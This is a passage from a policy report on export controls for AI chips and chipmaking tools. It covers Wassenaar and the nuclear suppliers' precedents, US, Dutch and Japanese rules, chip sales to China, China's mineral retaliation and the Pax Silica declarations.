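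This arrangement was tolerable for a quarter of a century because Russia was a customer that the West hoped to integrate. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members wanted to deny it certain goods, but they needed its consent to list new controls on them. According to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*, Russia has since frequently vetoed proposed controls on technologies relevant to its own forces, and it reportedly used the exchange of information to collect intelligence. Russia has also blocked newcomers. A Montenegrin government document, cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), blames Russia for holding up Montenegro's entry although Montenegro had met all the conditions.

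Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement published revised lists on 5 December 2025, as the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) records, so "deadlock" is a slightly misleading word. The chair's statement that month mentions updated advice for companies and continued contacts with the nuclear and missile groups. SIPRI also reports incremental updates, but says a Russian veto stopped several additions, which led a growing number of states and the EU to control those items outside the arrangement.

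Officials have also discussed continuing without Russia. WorldECR (2024) traces the "Wassenaar minus one" idea to a January 2024 meeting of American and European officials. Since Russia could veto its own expulsion, this would in practice mean creating a new group alongside the old one. The new group could agree faster, but its members would lose a forum where they still settle some technical questions with Moscow.

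### Suppliers with a common fear

People often infer from this history that rivals join a supplier group when they also supply the technology and fear that third parties will get it, and stay out when the group is targeting them.

| Group | Target | Rivals as members | How members decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | The Soviet bloc | None | Informal consensus, with a veto over one another's exports | Companies and front firms evaded it; it closed after the Cold War |
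| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | States that might turn civilian imports into weapons | Soviet Union from the start, China since 2004 | Consensus on rules, national licences | No full meetings from 1978 to early 1991; stricter rules from 1992; exemption for India in 2008 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | States seeking missiles for weapons of mass destruction | Russia since 1995; China applied without success | Consensus on rules, national licences | India joined in 2016 |
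| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | No named state | Russia from the start; China outside | Consensus on rules, national licences | Russia has blocked several additions since 2022 |

The Soviet case supports the inference best, because the Soviet Union belonged to one supplier group while it was the target of another, CoCom. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* records that, during the same years, President Ford instructed American officials to hold to their position in CoCom on depleted uranium returning from the Soviet Union, and to keep nuclear discussions there cooperative. The two blocs agreed on joint rules for nuclear exports to all other countries despite their hostility.

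The 1970s guidelines also placed no limits on the rivals' own arsenals, since they applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. One of Britain's stated aims in 1975 was that the guidelines should not affect its status as a nuclear power, and Stewart thinks the other nuclear powers probably set similar preconditions. Moscow could therefore help to restrain Pakistan or Brazil without giving up warheads or slowing its own programme.

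Russia belongs to both the nuclear group and Wassenaar, and it can block decisions in either because both decide by consensus. The nuclear group nevertheless adopted changes to its control lists after its 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenary meetings, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), made on behalf of the group's chair. That fits the inference, since Russia has less reason to obstruct rules about other countries' nuclear weapons than rules about its own supply of electronics. But the nuclear group deliberates in private, so a proposal that Russia stopped there might never become known.

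A common fear of third parties explains other cases less well. France, an ally and a supplier, nearly stayed out. China wanted to join the missile regime but could not, so the judgement of existing members matters as well as the rival's own interest. Russia entered Wassenaar when the West was easing Russia's access to technology, and the hope of trade explains that better than fear does. Russian sales to India and Chinese sales to Pakistan also showed that the fear does not always extend to friendly states. This history rules out the claim that rivals never join, but four groups and a handful of applicants are too few to establish a general rule about when they do.

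### Did the groups slow the spread of weapons?

Membership would matter little if the controls had no effect, and there is less evidence about their effect than the groups' reputation suggests. Stewart uses British government files to compare what the United States wanted from the nuclear group in 1974 with what members had agreed by 1977 and by 1992, and also follows Pakistan's purchases over that period.

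The early results were poor. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but mostly because of direct pressure from the United States. Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment instead. The engineer A. Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs from the European consortium URENCO in 1974, bought parts through its suppliers, and had working centrifuges by 1978. Most of the parts were dual-use goods that the trigger list did not cover. Stewart concludes that the supplier group would probably have coordinated controls on these goods if it had kept meeting, and that the actual controls came slowly and varied by country.

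That conclusion is counterfactual. Britain identified five other countries known to make the inverters, six more that might, and a third group that could if they wished, which included the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan itself. Even a functioning group of suppliers might only have delayed the programme. The evidence is also limited, because the files mainly record what British officials knew and the French archives on nuclear matters have been closed to researchers since 2008.

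A simple correlation between refusals and weapons programmes could make effective controls look useless. Suppliers refuse most often where they suspect a weapons programme, so the countries that meet the most refusals are also those trying hardest to get a bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group credits its guidelines with strengthening solidarity among suppliers and facilitating trade, but it gives no estimate of programmes prevented or delayed. A more modest judgement from January 1976 still seems fair. George Vest, an American official who had negotiated the guidelines, told Kissinger that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing the capability itself.

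### Where the nuclear comparison fails for AI

Proposals to model an AI regime on the nuclear one draw on a real similarity, since both technologies depend on scarce equipment from few suppliers. Belfield acknowledges that the comparison would weaken if developers learned to train strong models with much less computing power, or to spread training over many sites. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect better algorithms to make any fixed limit on training computation outdated, and want regulators to revise it regularly. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year.

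The civilian market is a larger obstacle. The trigger list covers equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, which most of the world's industry never buys. AI chips are closer to Pakistan's inverters, which also had civilian uses. A British official explained in 1979 that treating every export as dangerous would penalise ordinary trade, while trusting the buyer's stated purpose risked diversion. Inverters for centrifuges could at least be identified by the unusually high frequencies they had to produce. AI chips have no such distinguishing feature, and the same chip may train a medical model and a model for attacking computer networks within a week.

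The developers are also private companies, many of them in the supplier states. Under the nuclear rules, one government gives another assurances about the goods, and inspectors then visit the buyer. A similar rule for AI would leave out the companies most likely to create a dangerous capability first, unless their own governments regulated them. The nuclear trade also faced commercial pressure. In 1975 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and wanted to keep selling.

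Software is easier to copy than a centrifuge plant. Khan's designs could be copied too, but Pakistan still needed years of purchases to turn them into machines. Someone who obtains a trained model's parameters can pass on a perfect copy, and needs far less computing power to run the model than to train one. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models, but they do little about a model that has already spread.

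Finally, the NPT prohibits most states from making nuclear explosives, so the nuclear suppliers could agree on what inspections were for even when they disagreed about the inspections themselves. The prohibition still had to be defended, since India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. AI has no comparable treaty, and a model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them as well as attackers exploit them. Al Ramiah and colleagues include Wassenaar as one model for controlling computing power, but it has no treaty or inspectors, and its members have struggled to agree on control lists since one of them became the target.

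## How are chip and chip-tool controls coordinated?

Russia can block new entries on the Wassenaar lists, so the governments that matter most for chipmaking tools, those of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, agreed separately in January 2023 to restrict sales of these tools to China. Each then wrote restrictions into its own law. They have never published the agreement. It has no secretariat and, unlike CoCom, gives members no veto over each other's exports. The three governments cooperate because they share a worry about China and because the United States claims legal authority over many goods made abroad.

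### Three governments, three lists

The United States acted first and alone on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools. The tool rules depended on the factory as well as the product. An American company needed a licence to send almost anything to a Chinese plant that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips above a certain density. American citizens needed a licence to help such a plant, even if they worked for a foreign firm and handled no American goods.

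Lam Research, an American toolmaker, expected the US export controls to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese factories could take some of the orders American toolmakers lost to Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands, so the United States needed the Japanese and Dutch governments to restrict sales too. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. The text is secret, so the laws that followed are the best evidence of what they promised.

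Japan and the Netherlands both expanded their export controls on chip-making tools in 2023, and neither country's list names China as its target. Japan added 23 types of equipment from 23 July, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Exporters to 42 friendly countries and territories, which do not include China, get an easier procedure. From 1 September, the Dutch rules required licences for some deposition tools and for ASML's newer immersion lithography machines, from the model NXT:2000i upwards. China already could not buy EUV machines because the Dutch government had withheld the export licence since 2019.

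Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, were not on the Dutch list, although they too could print fine patterns with repeated exposures. American export rules do not normally cover a foreign machine if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 BIS cut that limit to zero for these machines when a Chinese plant would use them for advanced chips. The zero limit did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch added both models to their list in September 2024, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences.

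The October 2023 changes also closed some indirect routes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its license requirement for exporting chipmaking tools to China and Macau to cover 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules on chips.

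The three governments still differ on servicing and components. An immersion machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as it runs, and ASML has continued to maintain machines in China under Dutch licences. American rules also restrict components sold to Chinese toolmakers more closely than Dutch and Japanese rules do. This matters because a Chinese firm that cannot buy a foreign etching machine may still buy the valves and pumps to build its own. Older "dry" lithography machines remain largely free to sell. The MATCH Act, the American bill aimed at allied toolmakers, would close part of this gap. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill would cover immersion machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their rules, compared with 240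 in the April version.

### How American law reaches foreign-made goods

The United States can require a licence for the sale of some foreign-made chips, even if they contain no American parts and no American company is involved in the sale. Its foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods that are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. For example, the rule can apply when a South Korean factory uses an etching machine from California to make high-bandwidth memory for a Chinese buyer. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the rule can reach nearly all advanced chips. A company that defies it risks losing access to American machines, parts and software.

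The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote versions of the rule for AI chips and supercomputers. In December 2024 it added one for chipmaking tools and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

The version for tools exempts exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore deal mainly with their own governments, while toolmakers in South Korea, which was not on the list, must also follow American licensing rules. The exemption gives a government a reason to pass matching controls, because its companies would otherwise be subject to American licensing decisions as well as its own.

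A licence exception from September 2024, called Implemented Export Controls, works in a similar way. BIS began to require licences worldwide for several new items, including some chipmaking tools and quantum computers, but waived the requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. It checks equivalence item by item, so a country can qualify for one technology and not for another. The exception lets like-minded states build up a common list without Wassenaar's consensus rule and without giving Russia a vote.

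In the game between suppliers described earlier, both devices lower the cost of refusing to sell, but they also leave Washington in charge of the terms. If BIS later lengthens the American list, a partner that had matched it must choose again between matching the additions and losing its exemption.

### The AI Diffusion framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to set conditions for selling AI chips worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also placed the first American export control on model weights (a model's trained parameters), but exempted those of open-weight models.

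The framework divided countries into three tiers and rationed chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
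| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, with more for companies that met security conditions |
| Third | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Refusal in nearly all cases |

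Small orders did not count towards the national cap, so a university could still buy a few hundred chips. A large cloud company could apply for a general authorisation, on condition that it kept most of its computing power in first-tier countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the intended bargain as access in return for safety and security measures. The framework was more ambitious than a plain refusal because it offered conditional supply to most of the world.

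The rule never came into force. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Kharon quotes the bureau's complaint that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule. The second tier treated some allies oddly, placing Poland and Portugal below Germany even though all three belong to the European Union's single market. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one.

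On the same day, the bureau warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules and lead to fines or imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The reasoning, as with the foreign direct product rule, was that Huawei probably designed or made the chips with American technology.

### Chip sales to China, loosened and tightened

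Nvidia redesigned its chips each time the US changed its export threshold. The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion. Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculates far more slowly than an H100 but has plenty of fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

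In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip.

The next concession was larger and covered the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. Its limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that product to American customers.

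The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An H200 made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on its way to China, because a US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and the new policy covers only exports from American soil. This route also lets the government collect a 25% charge.

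US permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China did not lead quickly to sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers was growing while both governments scrutinised deliveries.

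China also required import licences. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the January rule, under which there is still a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

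Chinese companies had been using chips abroad for years, through subsidiaries or by renting them. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. Beijing criticised the guidance. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers regarded it as a clarification of existing law.

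Renting chips was a much bigger gap. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer train a model on them, even though Nvidia could not have sold the developer the same chips. Before the replacement rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026).

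That rule appeared on 16 November 2026, as President Trump set off for China, and took effect on 19 November, the day he met President Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. This is unusual for an export rule and suggests that the White House had lost patience with the bureau.

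Its main provision requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

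The rule also requires licences for advanced chips exported to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American-owned company. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion framework, including the control on model weights, but still applies the foreign direct product rule to AI chips worldwide. Washington now lists a few countries where it expects diversion, instead of classifying every country.

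Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt. Alibaba runs an online shop and ByteDance a social media business, but both also train large models, so how well the exemption works depends on how well someone can check what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But those classifiers separated AI training from other computing, which is easier than telling a shopping recommender from a language model, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

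Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen did not settle the dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm words and hope of progress on farm trade, which is easier to agree on.

### Smuggling

Renting was legal, but smugglers also bought restricted chips through front companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and shipped them to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court cases, online advertisements and sellers' claims. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a single case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

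Smuggling chips and renting them out can be hard to tell apart. Free Press Journal's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* reports that American officials have been investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed since 2024 over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. An inspector who finds the chips in the declared building knows that nobody moved them, but still has to find out who is using them.

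Chips that metered their own use would make such checks easier. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough were in use. He warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would leave governments fewer factories where they could require the feature.

### China's retaliation through minerals

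China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023, a month before the Dutch rules on chip-tool exports took effect. Both metals go into specialised chips and optical equipment, and China produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium. It added graphite that December and antimony in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its rules on tools and memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

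Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, gave Beijing much more leverage. China refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May.

On 9 October 2025 China went further, with a rule closely resembling the American ones. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. China would review applications for uses in advanced chips case by case. The rule was a notable change for Beijing, which had long condemned American claims of this kind as "long-arm jurisdiction".

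The Affiliates Rule of the previous month was probably the immediate trigger for China's October measures. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, and the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, BIS suspended the rule for a year, to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In exchange, China suspended its October measures and promised general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Later meetings extended the wider trade truce to 10 January 2027.

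The US government had usually described its export controls as non-negotiable security measures, but here it traded one for minerals. The exchange shows that a buyer with a chokepoint of its own can change the suppliers' incentives. China did this far more forcefully than the Soviet Union, which had tried it with grain. China's success was still limited, because the controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place. The United States and its partners have since looked for other sources of minerals, partly through the American-led group Pax Silica, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

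### What the controls cost allied companies

The controls at first brought allied toolmakers a boom in sales, as Chinese factories bought whatever tools they could still get. China's share of ASML's machine sales nearly tripled in two years. Much of that business now depends on whether the US Congress passes the MATCH Act. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

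Dutch ministers have publicly objected to the bill. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling it "extremely unwise" and reports that his foreign minister made the same case in Beijing a week earlier. The outlet belongs to the Chinese state and has a strong motive to publicise disagreements among allies, but the European Union's trade commissioner has also criticised the bill. Congress may not vote on it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

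South Korea's companies have a different problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips in China with American tools. The United States had given their Chinese factories standing permission to import equipment, but replaced it with annual licences at the end of 2025. Both firms must now plan factories that last for decades while depending on a US decision every year.

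The Affiliates Rule would also have restricted Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese owner was on the American list. On 30 September 2025, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions, citing fears that the owner would move production and know-how to China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of parts that cost a few cents each. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

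### Time bought and replacement hastened

The effects of the controls are hard to measure, and the easiest figures to find are the most misleading. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, publishes equipment sales by country, and China's statistics office counts every chip that Chinese factories make.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment sold in China | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
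| China's share of ASML's machine sales | 14% | 29% | 41% |
| Chips made in China | 324 billion | 351 billion | 451 billion |

China bought 75% more chipmaking equipment in 2024 than in 2022 and made 39% more chips. These increases do not mean the controls failed completely. Most of those chips are simple ones for cars, appliances and phones, which the controls do not cover, and buyers stockpiled some of the equipment because they expected tighter rules. The figures do show that a partial control with a long warning period can increase sales for a while.

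Advanced AI chips are a better test, and the evidence of delay there is stronger. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Even Huawei's output depended partly on a failure of the controls. CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, ordered through other companies that hid the real customer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of all AI computing power, which suggests that the American share is much larger, although the two studies do not measure quite the same thing.

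Chinese developers have also complained about the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that it had never been short of money.

The main evidence for faster replacement comes from the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in looser rules, but James also found that domestic chips were taking over the market by August 2026. The state has helped Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a national network that pools different kinds of chips, including stockpiled American ones. It also reports that more than 30 cities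 were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023. China launched the network in 2021, so the American rules of 2022 may have sped up its development but did not cause it.

The controls' effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have developed without them. The evidence is most consistent with delay in lithography, where Chinese machines remain far behind and the three governments' control lists mostly match. It is weaker for chips, because Chinese developers could rent chips abroad that they could not import, and because the US government reversed its decision on the H20 within three months. AI chips are also where Chinese buyers have gone furthest in replacing foreign products with domestic ones.

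Selling to China again may not restore a supplier's old leverage, which returns only if a buyer is willing to depend on the supplier again. When the United States allowed sales of the H200 chip, Beijing itself rationed imports to keep customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, even though this somewhat hurt its own AI companies.

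## What does Pax Silica bind its members to?

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that aims to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, including minerals, electricity, chips and models. Its founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, dates from December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026. Signing it creates no legal obligation. The members have declared shared aims on investment, technology and security, but they have not published a list of products they will all refuse to sell.

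### From seven signatories to 25

The State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signing that day. This seems to be a mistake, because MeriTalk counted Qatar as the eighth country when it signed on 12 January 2026.

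Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) attended the launch as guests. Guests can take part in the discussions but have not endorsed the Declaration. They can sign it later, as the EU did in June 2026.

Much of the growth came with the second summit that month. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the State Department announced nine new parties on 25 June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten for the whole week. Kazakhstan became the first member from Central Asia, and Italy joined in July. ITIF puts the total at 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two totals agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

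At the same summit, 35 governments signed a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. The signatories express a "desire" for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation, and agree that AI should rest on trusted collaboration and fair competition. MLex summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Only 25 parties have signed the Declaration, so at least ten governments have signed the statement without endorsing the Declaration's passages on protecting technology.

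### The wording of the Declaration

Signatories of the Declaration mostly "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Their firmest promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text contains no control list and doesn't require signatories to tell each other when they refuse a sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines aren't a treaty either, but they specify the controlled equipment, the conditions of sale and when members should consult one another. The Declaration is weak mainly because it has so few such specifics, and making it legally binding would not change much.

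It also exists in two versions. The Lithuanian government's website carries a *Pax Silica Declaration* that is milder than the one from the launch.

| Subject | December 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Unfair competition | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Protecting sensitive technology | Coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperate on enforcement, with no mention of such countries |
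| Data centres, cables and networks | Build "only" trusted ones, free from those countries' control | Build trusted ones |

The later version also drops a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. Neither version names China, but the first includes a category that would obviously cover it, and the second does not. A government that trades heavily with China can sign the new wording more easily. Neither version has a clause specifying which one applies to the founders.

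The EU's reservations show how little a signatory has to give up. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June. The Commission had already assured member states that the text was "not legally binding" and would not affect the EU's freedom to regulate. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission also said that participation would not affect export controls or foreign investment screening. Those are the two powers a supplier group would most need to coordinate.

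### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The other 15 signatories of the first Declaration, including the EU and Kazakhstan, did not sign that day. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, lists the same ten and no later signatories.

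The ten agreed on a common framework for deciding what needs protection. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes its two categories. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Governments could use these criteria to draw up a control list, but they would still have to agree on the items.

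The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of advanced AI in important economic sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The last of these seems the natural place to compare export controls, though the supply chain group might do so too. The first two focus on promoting AI. The declaration calls for each country to strengthen enforcement of its own rules on sensitive technology, but it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

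Pax Silica doesn't lift any restrictions either. One day after Singapore signed as an "aligned partner", the American rule on remote access singled out the country and four others for licensing of advanced chips. A founding member therefore got stricter treatment than many countries outside the group.

Chinese state media regard the San Francisco Declaration as a blockade. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". It argues that AI depends on shared software, an international division of labour in hardware and varied markets, so if China is excluded, costs will rise and the members' companies will lose customers. The Declaration contains no trade restrictions, so "blockade" is the wrong word. But the charge of exclusivity is fair, because the original Declaration refers to "countries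 of concern", and Nvidia and ASML have made the same argument about lost customers.

### Money announced and money spent

On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. At an event recorded in CFR's *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, called the fund a way to "leverage public dollars". The department still had to work with Congress to allocate the money, and Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

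In August the department invited bids for a second project, the Silicon Highway, a system in Panama that would verify cargo with cryptographic records and use AI to pick out risky shipments. It offered up to $50 million, including for a possible expansion to other countries, and closed applications after eight days. The official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, possibly for clerical reasons. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract or started work. An award may exist outside the records it searched, but a year after the launch there is no confirmed spending from either project.

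Even if all $300 million arrived, it would be a small sum for this industry. The data centre complex that Kazakhstan plans with an American developer has a budget of $10 billion. Any large sums that Pax Silica brings its members will come from companies and sovereign funds, and it will be hard to tell which of those investments would have happened anyway.

### The letter about choosing sides

In August 2026 a draft letter suggested that the State Department wanted membership to carry more commitment. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the United States was preparing to warn dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, quotes it: "To be part of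 everything is to be part of nothing." The draft also called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription", although at least ten of the addressees had never signed the declaration.

The draft had no date and did not name China. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China replied that forcing countries to take sides would hinder global progress and serve nobody's interests, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

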